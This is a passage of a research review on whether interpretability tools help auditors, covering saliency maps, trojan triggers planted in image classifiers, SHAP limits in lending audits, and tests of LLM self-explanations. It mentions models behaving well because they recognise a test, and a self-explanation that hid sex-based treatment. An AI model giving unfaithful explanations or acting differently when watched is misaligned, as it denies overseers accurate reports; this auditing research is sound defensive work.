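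Suppose a model gives strange answers when a picture contains a smiley emoji, but none of an auditor's 50,000 test pictures contains one. A saliency map scores only the parts of the picture it is drawn on, so no map will highlight the emoji, however faithful the method is. The same limit applies to a grid of plain examples and to any other method that only describes how a model handles a given dataset. If the auditor does have pictures with the emoji, the strange answers are already visible, and a saliency map can add only the location of the cause.

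The researchers tested whether saliency maps could locate patch triggers. They gave 16 methods pictures that contained the triggers and measured how closely each map matched the patch's true position. The test involved no human participants. For comparison, they used an edge detector, which outlines objects without using any information about the model. Most methods struggled to beat it. Five did modestly better on average, and only one, occlusion, beat it consistently. Occlusion covers one region of the picture at a time and records how much the output changes. It can still miss flaws that involve very small features, very large ones or several at once.

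### Building the trigger from scratch

Feature synthesis works backwards from an output to an input that would produce it. In its simplest form, software starts with a meaningless picture and adjusts it to raise the model's score for a chosen class t:

x* = argmaxₓ [sₜ(x) − λR(x)]

Here sₜ(x) is the model's score for class t, R(x) is a penalty for unnatural-looking pictures, and λ sets the size of that penalty. At each step, the software calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the score, which normally requires white-box access. If training has linked smiley faces to "bullfrog", the picture with the highest bullfrog score may contain something like a smiley face, even though the auditor had no picture of one.

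Other versions look for a small patch that raises the score when the software pastes it at random positions on many different pictures. The robust feature-level adversaries method requires the patch to come from an image generator, which makes it more likely to look like a real object. One of the researchers' own two variants trains the generator itself to produce such patches. The other, SNAFUE, searches a collection of 265,457 real pictures for those that affect the model in a similar way. SNAFUE cannot return a trigger that is missing from its collection, so it shares part of the limit that synthesis avoids. When the researchers added the four actual trigger patches to the collection, SNAFUE ranked the right patch among its ten best in only two of the four cases.

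Casper and colleagues then tested whether people could recognize the triggers. Each of nine methods produced ten pictures per trojan. A different group of 100 people judged each method's pictures, and a tenth group judged the pictures from all nine methods. For each trojan, participants chose which of eight options the pictures resembled, so random guessing would be correct 12.5% of the time. The averages below for each kind of trojan are based on the study's scores for individual trojans.

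| Method | Patches | Styles | Natural features | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nine combined | 58% | 8% | 81% | 49% |
| Robust adversaries, original | 51% | 12% | 80% | 47% |
| Robust adversaries, trained generator | 42% | 13% | 71% | 42% |
| SNAFUE | 29% | 10% | 77% | 39% |
| Visualization of the output class, CPPN | 62% | 6% | 45% | 37% |
| Adversarial patch | 48% | 18% | 25% | 30% |
| Visualization of inner neurons, CPPN | 29% | 10% | 33% | 24% |
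| TABOR | 20% | 27% | 9% | 18% |
| Visualization of the output class, Fourier | 12% | 13% | 11% | 12% |
| Visualization of inner neurons, Fourier | 11% | 18% | 7% | 12% |

(CPPN and Fourier are two ways of encoding the picture while the software adjusts it. TABOR is an older method for recovering trojans.)

The best methods helped people a great deal with natural features, even though those triggers worked less reliably than the others. No method worked for styles. TABOR scored 27% on styles, but its pictures resembled noise, and the researchers suspect the noise happened to look more like the right option than the wrong ones. People chose among words for natural features and among images for patches and styles, so the three kinds can be compared only roughly.

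This task was much easier than an audit in some ways. Participants chose from eight options that included the answer, a list real auditors would not have. The researchers also directed the methods at the class that each trojan produced, whereas an auditor might have to search all 1,000 classes. Every question involved a real trojan, so the survey could not measure false alarms. The Two4Two study could measure them because background and posture were irrelevant.

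Feature synthesis is still a promising way to find leads, because an auditor can check them without relying on the tool. If the synthesized pictures look like forks, the auditor can put forks in ordinary photographs and count the classifier's errors. The researchers did something similar when they used SNAFUE on a smaller classifier and found flaws that nobody had planted. For example, pasting a cat onto a picture of an envelope could make that classifier label the envelope a carton.

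### Naming secret triggers

A later contest was closer to a real search. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes four more natural-feature trojans in the same classifier. The organizers kept the triggers secret, and entrants had to name them without a list of options. For instance, they had to work out that a spoon in an image made the model output "lawn mower".

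Of the five entries, two named all four triggers, two named three, and one named only the spoon. One of the two winning entries also beat the earlier record of 49% in the multiple-choice survey. These results show that experts with good tools can find some hidden triggers they have never seen. However, both winning methods compared the altered classifier with a clean one, which an outside auditor may not have. The style trojans remained very difficult.

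### Where saliency maps helped

Saliency maps can help people when the pictures contain the flaw. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022) asked 1,150 people to learn how classifiers behaved. In each of three rounds, participants studied five pictures and the model's answers, with or without saliency maps, and then predicted its answers to seven new pictures without maps. Some participants saw maps unrelated to the model, to test whether any map at all made people pay closer attention.

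In one task, the model used the background, such as snow or grass, to tell huskies from wolves. Averaged over the three rounds, people predicted 62% of its answers without maps and 82% with maps from Grad-CAM, a popular method that highlights broad regions of an image. With unrelated maps, they predicted 59%, so the benefit came from what the Grad-CAM maps showed. In another task, the model sorted leaves from two plant families that non-experts find hard to tell apart. The best maps raised people's accuracy in predicting its answers from 75% to about 85%.

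In the last task, the model often confused kit foxes with red foxes. People predicted 60% of its answers without maps, and none of the six saliency methods helped. Colin and colleagues think this is because a saliency map shows which part of the image influenced the model's answer, but not which feature of that part mattered. Knowing the location was nearly enough for the husky model, since anyone can see that the highlighted area is snow. But people can't tell from a highlighted fox ear whether the model used its width, point or colour.

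The researchers tested this idea by measuring how alike the highlighted regions of the two classes looked. The maps helped less when the regions looked more alike. This evidence is only suggestive because it comes from three tasks, but it fits the Two4Two result, where highlighting the animal could not separate its colour from its shape.

Across the two tasks where maps helped, methods that did well on a common test of faithfulness tended, if anything, to help people less. The test removes the most highlighted pixels and measures how far the model's score falls.

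### Believing wrong predictions

An auditor might also use explanations to identify a model's mistakes. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2022) tested this in 19 studies with 50 people each. In one task, participants saw a photograph of a bird and an explanation of the model's prediction, and judged whether the prediction was correct. The researchers hid the names of the species so that people had to rely on the explanation.

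| Explanation | Correct predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% |

BagNet classifies an image by adding up evidence from small regions of it. ProtoPNet and ProtoTree compare parts of the image with parts of training images, so their explanations have the form "this wing looks like that wing".

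With all four methods, people believed more than half of the wrong predictions. If a model is right on 80% of pictures, it would be right on about 81% of those where people using Grad-CAM believed its prediction, so their judgement would give an auditor almost no information. Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations create trust even in wrong predictions. That is plausible, but no group judged the predictions without explanations, so the study cannot show how much of the trust the explanations caused.

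In a harder task, people saw explanations for four possible classes and had to choose the correct one. With Grad-CAM maps of bird pictures, they chose correctly 71.2% of the time when the model was right. When the model was wrong, which is when an auditor would most need the maps, they chose correctly only 26.4% of the time, about the same as guessing.

Participants still liked having explanations. On average, they would switch to a model without them only if it was about 6 to 11 percentage points more accurate, with the larger figure for high-risk uses. Their ratings of their own understanding fell slightly after they saw their scores.

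### Newer vision models

All these results are several years old, and many current image classifiers are vision transformers, which split a picture into small squares and mix information between the squares at each layer. As of December 2026, no published study seems to have repeated the Two4Two or trojan experiments with human participants on a vision transformer. The earlier scores may therefore be a poor guide to how well auditors would do today.

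Some evidence suggests that mixing information from different parts of a picture makes explanations less faithful. *Keeping Parts Honest* (Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams, 2026) examined transformer classifiers that explain a decision by crediting parts of the picture, such as a bird's wing. The activations at the wing also carry information from the rest of the bird, so the explanation may credit the wing with evidence from elsewhere. When the researchers made existing models process each part separately, accuracy on bird pictures fell by 33 to 82 percentage points. When they painted over a part with a plain colour, existing models still gave it 75% to 95% of its original credit.

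The researchers built a classifier that processes the parts separately from the start and adds terms for pairs of parts. It kept only 3% of the credit after the same change, and its explanations predicted the effect of removing a part much better than the alternatives' explanations did (a rank correlation of 0.94, against at most 0.34). An auditor could be more confident that such a model used the parts its explanations credited. But people can also misread faithful explanations, as the Two4Two study showed with counterfactual backgrounds.

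*DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) is a recent feature synthesis method that searches for text prompts that make an image generator produce pictures a classifier assigns strongly to one class. A language model then describes what the pictures have in common and writes a report on possible biases, all without training data. In one part of the evaluation, 100 people compared the synthesized pictures with heatmaps of the regions the classifier attended to. They saw more similarities in meaning and context with *DEXTER* than with an earlier method, which did better on shape, texture and colour.

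In *ConEx* (2026), 58 people matched a highlighted concept in one picture to examples of the same concept in others. This task measured whether people could relate one kind of explanation to other pictures, but a person could match every concept correctly and still miss a planted flaw. Sixt and colleagues had argued in 2022 that matching pictures to concepts is too simple a task to show whether people have learned anything about the model.

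Human studies may be rare partly because they are hard to scale. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes recent work that replaces human participants with language models, and warns that these models can bypass the explanations they are supposed to use. A high score from such a model would be weak evidence that the explanation helped. But Kim and colleagues spent only $70 on one of their 50-person studies, and say the real obstacles are the time and expertise needed to design a good one.

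## Testing whether a lending model uses a forbidden feature

A lending model usually takes a row of numbers as input, so an auditor can change one number and leave the others unchanged. Suppose a lender claims that its model ignores an applicant's age. The auditor could send pairs of applications that differ only in age and compare the decisions, or ask for explanations of some decisions and check whether age appears in them. The explanations help only if they let the auditor check the claim with fewer queries or more certainty than the pairs do.

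### A formal version of the audit

*XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) sets up this comparison as an exchange between an auditor and a data scientist who keeps the model secret. The auditor sends one input at a time, and the data scientist returns the model's decision with an explanation of an agreed type. Once the auditor has seen enough, the auditor decides whether the model uses the feature. The auditor knows the model's family in advance, such as linear models or decision trees, and the data scientist answers truthfully. Both assumptions make explanations more useful than they might be in a real audit.

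The model is sensitive to age if two applications that are identical except for age get different decisions. Yadav and colleagues call such a pair responsive. Let s be the share of all possible pairs that are responsive. For a chosen ε and δ, an auditing method succeeds if it meets two conditions:

- When s = 0, it always answers no.
- When s > ε, it answers yes with probability at least 1 − δ.

The definition promises nothing when s lies between 0 and ε, where responsive pairs exist but are rare.

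As a baseline, the auditor can send random pairs and answer yes as soon as one is responsive. By the 3/n estimate for random testing, 300 pairs, or 600 applications, are enough for ε = 1% and δ = 5%. This method needs no explanations and works for any family of models. Anybody can check a yes by resubmitting the responsive pair. If the auditor finds no such pair, they can conclude only that responsive pairs are probably rarer than 1%.

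*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) applies a similar test to hiring software. The test queries the software twice per decision, once with protected proxies (inputs that stand in for a protected trait) neutralized. Every flag comes with a specific decision that changed, but the test misses any proxy that is not on the auditor's list. The same gap exists in lending. A model that ignores age could still favour older people through the length of their credit history, so proving that it ignores age does not show that it treats age groups alike.

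Direct tests take fewer queries when auditors see more of the model's output. In *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026), auditors checking a fairness gap between groups needed the most queries when they saw only decisions, fewer when they saw the model's scores, and the fewest when they saw the raw numbers behind those scores. Scores should also help auditors compare pairs of applications that differ only in age, since a change in age may move the score without changing the decision.

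### One query for a linear model

For a lending model, a counterfactual explanation is the nearest application that would get a different decision. If the model is linear, this one application can replace all 300 pairs.

Suppose the model assigns numerical values to income, age and savings, then adds them using the weights (2, 0, 1). It approves any score of at least 10. An applicant with values (2, 1, 1) scores 2×2 + 0×1 + 1×1 = 5, so the model refuses the loan. The auditor cannot see the weights but receives the nearest application the model would approve.

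That application needs 5 more points. The shortest route follows the direction of the weights, and a step of t(2, 0, 1) adds t(2² + 0² + 1²) = 5t points. So t = 1, and the nearest approved application is (4, 1, 2), which is √5, or about 2.24, away from the original. Raising income alone would take a step of 2.5. Changing age would add distance without adding any points.

The auditor subtracts one application from the other and gets (2, 0, 1). The zero means that age has no weight. Because a linear model uses the same weights for everybody, this single query shows whether the model uses age for any applicant, and Yadav and colleagues prove that the method is always correct. The auditor does not need to know the exact weights, since any nonzero multiple of them has zeros in the same places.

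The explanation has to be exact. If the weight on age were 0.1, the nearest approved application would change age by only about 0.1, and rounding could hide that change.

### Why a curved boundary breaks the proof

Now suppose the model also adds 0.2(age − 1)² to the score. The applicant's age value is 1, so the extra term is zero and the score is still 5. The nearest approved application is still (4, 1, 2) and the change is still (2, 0, 1), so the explanation is the same as before. But the model now uses age. Someone with the same income and savings but an age value of 6 scores 4 + 5 + 1 = 10 and gets the loan.

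The boundary between refusal and approval is now a curved surface. Near (4, 1, 2) it runs parallel to the age axis, so a small change in age does not change the decision there. Elsewhere the boundary bends, which a single counterfactual cannot reveal.

A counterfactual that does change age is much stronger evidence. If the auditor restores the original age in it, the result is closer to the original application than the nearest approved one, so the model must refuse it. The counterfactual and this altered version differ only in age but get different decisions, which refutes the lender's claim. This argument works for any model. If the auditor doubts that the tool found the nearest approved application, one more query will show whether restoring the age changes the decision. A counterfactual that leaves age unchanged confirms the claim only if the auditor knows that the model is linear or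 has some similar limit.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) study how much such limits matter in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* They call an explanation informative if it rules out some behaviour on other inputs that the prediction alone would allow. The true nearest counterfactual is informative even for very complex models, because every closer input must get the original decision. Practical tools look for a close input but don't guarantee that it is the closest. If the model may be arbitrarily complex, the input they find reveals only the decision for one more applicant. The explanation is informative if the auditor knows, for example, that the model is a decision tree with a limited number of levels.

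### Anchors and decision paths

An anchor is a rule that covers the applicant and other people, most of whom get the same decision. For the linear model above, one anchor is "refuse if income is below 3 and savings are below 2". An anchor's precision is the share of the people it covers who get that decision, which is 100% here. Because this rule has 100% precision and doesn't mention age, it shows that age makes no difference to anyone it covers. At 99% precision, age could still decide the outcome for the other 1%, and even an anchor with 100% precision doesn't show how the model treats applicants outside it.

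In Yadav and colleagues' method, the auditor treats the applications inside a perfect anchor as extra examples with known answers, and uses them to work out a linear model's weights. In the worst case this doesn't reduce the number of queries needed, because the anchor may cover only applications whose decisions the auditor could already infer. Typical anchors did better in their simulation. On census data about income, the auditor reached a lower error with anchors than without them, using less than half as many queries.

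For a decision tree, the natural explanation is the path of conditions that led to the decision. If the forbidden feature appears on the path, the auditor concludes that the model uses it. Otherwise, the auditor changes one of the values on the path to reach a different branch and queries the model again. The table gives the average number of queries before the auditor found the feature, in trees with up to 15 levels.

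| Data | Feature | Nodes in the tree | Queries with paths | Queries with random testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | Gender | 1,158 | 10 | 160 |
| Forest cover | Wilderness area | 4,196 | 2 | 9 |
| Credit default | Sex | 1,030 | 54 | 905 |

These reductions are large, but every tree in the experiment contained the feature, so the numbers measure only how fast an auditor can find a violation. To confirm that a tree never uses sex, the auditor has to see every path, and in the worst case the work grows in proportion to the size of the tree. A path that includes sex is also slightly weaker evidence than a responsive pair, because both branches of a split can end in the same decision.

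Explanations supplied by the audited company can mislead. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) proves that an auditor who sees only the model's decisions and explanations can need an impractical number of queries to check the explanations.

### What a Shapley value measures

SHAP, a popular explanation tool, gives each feature a score called a Shapley value, an idea from game theory about how to share credit among players. Let v(J) be the model's average output when the features in a set J keep the applicant's values and the other features take values drawn from the data. Adding feature j to the set changes this average by v(J ∪ {j}) − v(J). The Shapley value is the average of that change over every order in which one could add the d features:

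φⱼ = Σ [|J|! (d − |J| − 1)! / d!] × [v(J ∪ {j}) − v(J)]

The sum runs over all sets J that do not contain j. The features' scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the applicant and its average output. A Shapley value therefore compares the applicant with an average, but the auditor wants to know how the output would change if the applicant's age changed.

With only one feature, the formula reduces to the model's output minus its average output. Suppose the feature takes the values 0, 1 and 2 equally often, and consider three models:

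| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Output at 2 | Average | Attribution at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises with the feature | 0 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Falls with the feature | 6 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Ignores the feature | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

For an applicant whose value for the feature is 1, the feature's attribution is 0 in all three models. An auditor who concluded from this that the models don't use the feature would be wrong about two of them.

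Explanations for more applicants would separate these models, since the attributions at 2 are 3, −3 and 0. But this does not always work. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (2025) constructs a model that depends on a feature whose Shapley value is zero for every input that occurs in the data. A small lending example shows how this can happen. Suppose half of all applicants are young with low incomes, the other half are old with high incomes, and the model gives these scores:

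| | Low income | High income |
|---|---|---|
| Young | 0 | 3 |
| Old | 2 | 1 |

The average score of real applicants is 0.5. For a young applicant with a low income, fixing age alone gives an average of (0 + 3)/2 = 1.5, and fixing income alone gives (0 + 2)/2 = 1. Fixing both gives 0. The Shapley value of age is the average of its effects in the two possible orders:

½(1.5 − 0.5) + ½(0 − 1) = 0

The same calculation gives 0 for old applicants with high incomes. Yet changing only a person's age moves the score from 0 to 2 for the first group and from 1 to 3 for the second, so comparing two applications that differ only in age would have exposed the dependence. The common version of SHAP misses it because it draws incomes without regard to age. Its averages therefore include young people with high incomes, who do not exist in the data, and the effects cancel.

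Günther and colleagues prove a more general result for decision trees of unlimited depth. An auditor cannot rule out any pattern of decisions on a random sample of applicants, no matter how many other applicants' Shapley values the auditor has collected. This standard is strict because it requires certainty. Günther and colleagues leave open what an auditor could conclude with high probability, and they still consider such explanations useful for exploring data or debugging.

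### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, ask whether any test based on attributions for one applicant can reliably tell two behaviours apart, such as "the output rises with this feature" and "the output falls". Their main theorem has three conditions:

- The attribution method is complete and linear. Complete means that the scores add up to the output minus its average. Linear means that if a model simply adds up a separate function of each feature, each score depends only on that feature's own function. SHAP meets both conditions, as does Integrated Gradients, which averages the model's slope between a reference input and the applicant.
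- The feature can vary continuously around the applicant's value, and the data used for comparison include some values outside the range that the auditor is asking about.
- The family of models is rich enough to combine the behaviour in question near the applicant with simple straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy this.

Under these conditions, a test's lowest detection rate cannot exceed its highest false-alarm rate. For example, if a test has at least a 90% chance of catching each model that uses age, it must also have at least a 90% chance of wrongly flagging some model that ignores age. Flagging 90% of models at random, without looking at the attributions, would do as well.

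The one-feature example shows the main idea of the proof. The attribution is the model's output minus its average output, so someone can leave the model's behaviour near the applicant unchanged and get any attribution they want by changing its behaviour elsewhere. Two models can therefore have the same attribution even if they differ in the way the auditor cares about.

The theorem concerns the worst case, and attributions might work better on the models that companies actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this with small neural networks on five tables of data, one of them about credit approval, and three sets of images. They raised or lowered each feature by up to 10% of its range and checked whether attributions predicted the effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every test. Simpler methods based on the model's local slope sometimes did much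 better on the tables, but no method did much better than guessing on the images. These tests cover small changes around individual inputs, so attributions might do better on other questions.

The theorem does not cover linear models, whose behaviour most attribution methods recover correctly. Attribution can still fail on other simple models. For one family of curves with a single input, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the sign of the attribution disagrees with the direction of the model's slope between 25% and 50% of the time. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) separately proves that scores for single features cannot describe extremely simple functions with a group of correlated features, although scores for whole groups can.

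Direct testing also remains possible. Suppose the auditor knows that the output cannot change faster than L times the change in a feature, and wants to detect an effect of at least ε within a distance δ of the applicant's value. (Here ε and δ are sizes of changes, not the error rates in *XAudit*.) An effect of that size at one point must leave some trace at nearby points, so a random test value has a reasonable chance of finding it. Bilodeau and colleagues show that n random queries detect the effect with probability

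1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

and never raise a false alarm. With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, each query has a 40% chance of success, so five queries detect the effect about 92% of the time. If the auditor has to vary ten features together, a success becomes far less likely and the number of queries rises to roughly 20,000. Testing one named feature for one applicant is cheap, then, but searching for an unknown combination of proxies is not. To extend the verdict to all applicants, the auditor still has to sample them, as in the test with 300 pairs.

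### How professionals read the plots

An auditor who knew all these limits could still use attribution plots to find leads. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) tested how well data scientists do this. They introduced common faults into census data on income. For example, they replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average age, which made the model's predictions jump at 38. Eleven professionals at a large technology company explored the data and a model, each using either SHAP or a tool that displayed a generalized additive model (GAM). A GAM adds up a separate curve for each feature, so people can see the whole model.

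The sessions covered six issues, and participants noticed 2.5 of them on average, even though any expression of confusion or suspicion counted as noticing. Four of the 11 noticed the problem with age, and only one noticed that the data listed the same type of employer under three names. Participants still rated their confidence that they understood the plots at 5.6 out of 7. One participant saw the jump at 38 and wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

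Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. For about half, the researchers rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, so they did respond to the content of the plots. But they were not significantly more likely to voice suspicion about the model or the tool, and they did not rate the model significantly less ready for use. Across the whole survey, about two thirds of participants rated the model's readiness for use above neutral.

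Depending on the type of plot, only 2% to 6% of participants could accurately describe the axis that showed the scores, and about half did not understand it at all. Many thought it showed the model's predictions or the true answers. Someone who makes that mistake is unlikely to realize that a model can use a feature whose Shapley value is zero.

People who used the GAM read their plots more accurately than people who used SHAP. The two groups looked at different models, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the explanation method. Participants with more machine learning experience also read the plots more accurately and were less willing to approve the model.

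More recent evidence suggests that expertise does not solve the problem. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues observed 12 experts and 11 novices using SHAP on passenger data from the Titanic. On ten questions about the data and the model, novices averaged 80.9% and experts 74.2%. The groups were small, so the difference has a margin of error of about 15 points either way and could easily be due to chance. The two groups were about equally confident.

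They worked very differently, however. Novices studied the plots closely and tended to treat them as the truth about the model. Experts skimmed them, distrusted scores whose calculation they could not follow, and often preferred to write their own code. That caution would suit an auditor, but several experts also blamed SHAP for faults in the data or the model, and so dismissed useful warnings. Only two correctly recognized that SHAP had revealed the faults rather than caused them.

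The experts were all 30 or younger, and the researchers classified people mainly by their scores on an AI literacy test, so experienced auditors might behave differently. Neither this study nor Kaur and colleagues' included a group that worked without an interpretability tool, so the results show how people misread the plots but not whether they would have found more faults without the plots.

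## Predicting a model's next answer from an explanation

If someone learns how a model works from an explanation, they should be able to predict what the model will do in other cases. The counterfactual simulation test measures this. A person sees an input, the model's output and an explanation, and then predicts the model's output on a changed version of the input.

Suppose a chatbot refuses to help a nurse from Lagos appeal a tax fine, and explains that it does not answer questions about foreign tax law. An auditor who believes this would predict that the chatbot will also refuse a nurse from Berlin. If it helps the second nurse, its explanation for the first refusal was wrong, or at best incomplete.

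### What the test measures

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes counterfactual tests from forward simulation, in which people predict a model's output from an input and its explanation. People can pass a forward test without learning much about the model, because the explanation may reveal the answer. *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* (Im, Andreas and Zhou, 2023) gives the example of a saliency map that highlights the top half of a picture whenever a model detects a bird and the bottom half whenever it does not. A person could predict every answer from these maps and still not know which features the model uses. In a counterfactual test, people predict the answer for a new input from the explanation of the original one, so the explanation is less likely to reveal the answer.

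The test matters to auditors because a claim about a model usually covers inputs nobody has tried. An auditor who can predict the model's behaviour on those inputs knows where the claim is most likely to fail.

But an auditor who can query the model can test its answers directly instead of predicting them. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which the language model Gemma 3 27B misread a short piece of code, giving the wrong range for a random number function in 26 of 30 answers. When an AI investigator renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30. This showed, without any interpretability tool, that the names contributed to the mistake. A full investigation of 10 to 15 such experiments cost about $2 in fees for the investigating model.

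Karvonen and colleagues therefore use the prediction test as a proxy for harder questions that changing the prompt cannot settle, such as whether a model behaved well because it recognized that it was being tested. But an explanation might help with prediction and not with those harder questions, or the reverse. Because the researchers choose the changed inputs, a high score also does not show that the auditor would have thought to try them.

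### Predicting GPT-4's answers

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested whether a language model's self-explanations, the reasons it gives for its answers, help people predict what it will do. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 answered yes-or-no questions that require some background knowledge, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. Each model explained itself in two ways, by reasoning step by step before answering and by justifying its answer afterwards.

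The researchers then made seven follow-ups to each question. The same three models each wrote one, and the other four came from set kinds of edit:

- Added context: one or two relevant facts go into the question.
- Changed word: a synonym or a broader term replaces a key word.
- Changed strength: a word such as "all" becomes "some".
- Flipped premise: an "if" clause removes the reason for the original answer. GPT-4 wrote these.

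The human study used 50 questions with 350 follow-ups, and only GPT-4's explanations. The 28 volunteers were all university students. Most used language models often, but only two had in-depth knowledge of explainable AI. In the first phase, they saw a question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up. They rated their confidence from 1 to 5, predicted GPT-4's answer to the follow-up and wrote down their reasons. In the second phase, they also saw GPT-4's explanation. This before-and-after design follows earlier work, including *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020), which tested whether people could predict a model better after seeing explanations.

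| Follow-up | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Added context | 76% | 82% |
| Changed word | 76% | 80% |
| Changed strength | 82% | 84% |
| Flipped premise | 36% | 40% |
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| All | 61.4% | 63.4% |

Accuracy rose by two percentage points, or about 7 more correct predictions on the 350 follow-ups. If the predictions were independent, the margin of error would be more than five points either way, so chance could easily explain the gain. Average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38.

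The second phase repeated the questions from the first, and no group went through it without explanations. Some of the change in both figures may therefore come from seeing the questions a second time. Hong and Roth conclude that explanations modestly and unevenly improve people's ability to anticipate the model, but the evidence for any improvement in accuracy is weak.

The kind of follow-up affected accuracy much more than the explanation did. People predicted over 80% of answers correctly when only the strength of a word had changed, but did worse than guessing when the premise had flipped. A researcher could therefore make predicting from the same explanations look easy or impossible by choosing different follow-ups.

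### When an explanation helps

Hong and Roth also read the reasons that participants gave, and describe four kinds of case.

Explanations helped when they stated a criterion that the model also applied to the follow-up question. One explanation mentioned programmes that give eligible students free or cheaper school lunches. A participant inferred from this that few students are guaranteed lunch, and used that to predict the model's next answer.

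Other follow-up questions were so close to the original that people predicted the same answer. They were usually right, so the explanation could do little to improve their predictions.

Explanations were also of little use when the follow-up changed a condition they did not address. One explanation was that a dealer could buy a Boeing 737-800 "if all conditions align". The follow-up changed the conditions, and the participant could not tell whether GPT-4 would still answer yes.

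In the remaining cases, the explanation contained a persuasive detail that did not determine the model's next answer. For example, one explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. Some people in such cases changed a correct prediction to a wrong one.

The practice example in the study's instructions shows why it can be hard to predict a model's next answer from its explanation. GPT-4 answers that Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could not replace the pins in a bowling alley. It explains that pins have specific dimensions and weights, and that Oscars are awards that bowling would damage. The follow-up question asks whether the Oscars could replace the pins if somebody modified them to match the size, shape and weight of standard pins. The first reason suggests that the answer will change to yes, while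 the second suggests that it will stay no. Both reasons are sensible, but a reader cannot tell which one the model relied on.

An auditor can test each stated reason by changing only the part of the input it refers to. If the answer does not change, the reason was probably not decisive. Hong and Roth chose their cases to illustrate patterns and did not count how often each pattern occurred, so their study does not show how often a persuasive detail misleads people.

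### Larger gains for AI predictors

The same study had language models make the predictions, and their scores rose by 15 to 30 percentage points on average when they saw explanations. Much of the increase came from guessing more often. The AI predictors could decline to guess, which counted as a wrong answer, while people always had to choose. In one comparison, GPT-4.1's overall accuracy rose from 48.8% to 69.3% when it saw GPT-4's step-by-step explanations. It guessed on 59% of questions without them and 80% with them. On the questions where it guessed, its accuracy rose only from 82.6% to 86.8%. The AI predictors also agreed with people on only about 60% of predictions, so their scores are a poor guide to how much explanations help people.

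Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, required their AI predictors to answer every time, and still found a benefit. They tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases, mostly from real data on subjects such as heart disease, income and staff turnover. The two cases in a pair differed in at most two attributes. Five other models predicted the answer to the second case, with and without an explanation of the first. The researchers measured the share of the predictors' errors that explanations removed:

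gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, raising accuracy from 70% to 80% removes a third of the errors. The gain ranged from 11% to 37%, depending on the model. The people in Hong and Roth's study gained about 5% by the same formula, although the questions and models were different.

To test whether models know things about themselves that other models don't, Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. Average gains ranged across model families from 30% to 36% with self-explanations and from 28% to 33% with the substitutes. The small difference suggests that models have some self-knowledge. But most of the benefit came from reasons that another model could also give, so a useful self-explanation is not strong evidence that the model has reported its own reasoning.

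Between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading: all five predictors got the second case wrong after reading them. In one moral dilemma, going straight would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved. An auditor who believed the stated principle would have missed that the model was treating men and women differently. This may not be typical of social bias, since explanations in the income data were no more likely to mislead when race, sex or age changed. But an average gain of a third does little to help an auditor who is looking for this kind of exception.

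Karvonen and colleagues tested three tools that read a model's activations, including one that turns them into text. None helped AI predictors do better than they did by reading the conversation alone.

### Practitioners with saliency maps

Im and colleagues ran a counterfactual test with people who had machine learning experience. A classifier detected buses and trains, and participants predicted whether blurring part of a picture would change the classifier's answer. They studied 32 examples and then judged 12 new pictures. Some saw saliency maps only while studying the examples, and others saw them throughout.

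The study also included a made-up "oracle" map, whose highlighting followed simple rules and revealed most of the right answers. It served as a rough upper limit on how much saliency maps could help. People without maps were right 56.9% of the time.

| Map | Shown with examples only | Shown throughout |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 65.3% | 63.3% |
| Grad-CAM | 63.1% | 58.3% |
| Oracle | 54.2% | 68.1% |

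None of these scores differed significantly from the score without maps. Each score has a margin of error of 10 to 12 points, so the study could have missed a useful benefit. Colin and colleagues, with far more participants, found that maps raised accuracy by 20 points in their husky task.

The oracle result is still surprising, because those maps contained the answer but people had trouble reading it. Participants' descriptions of the classifier suggest that maps can also distract. When the classifier had found no bus or train, blurring the picture did not change its answer. Among people without maps, 83% mentioned this pattern, compared with 12.5% of those with SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM maps. One person with Grad-CAM maps thought instead that the classifier had trouble with vehicles seen from certain angles.

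### Deciding with a model's help

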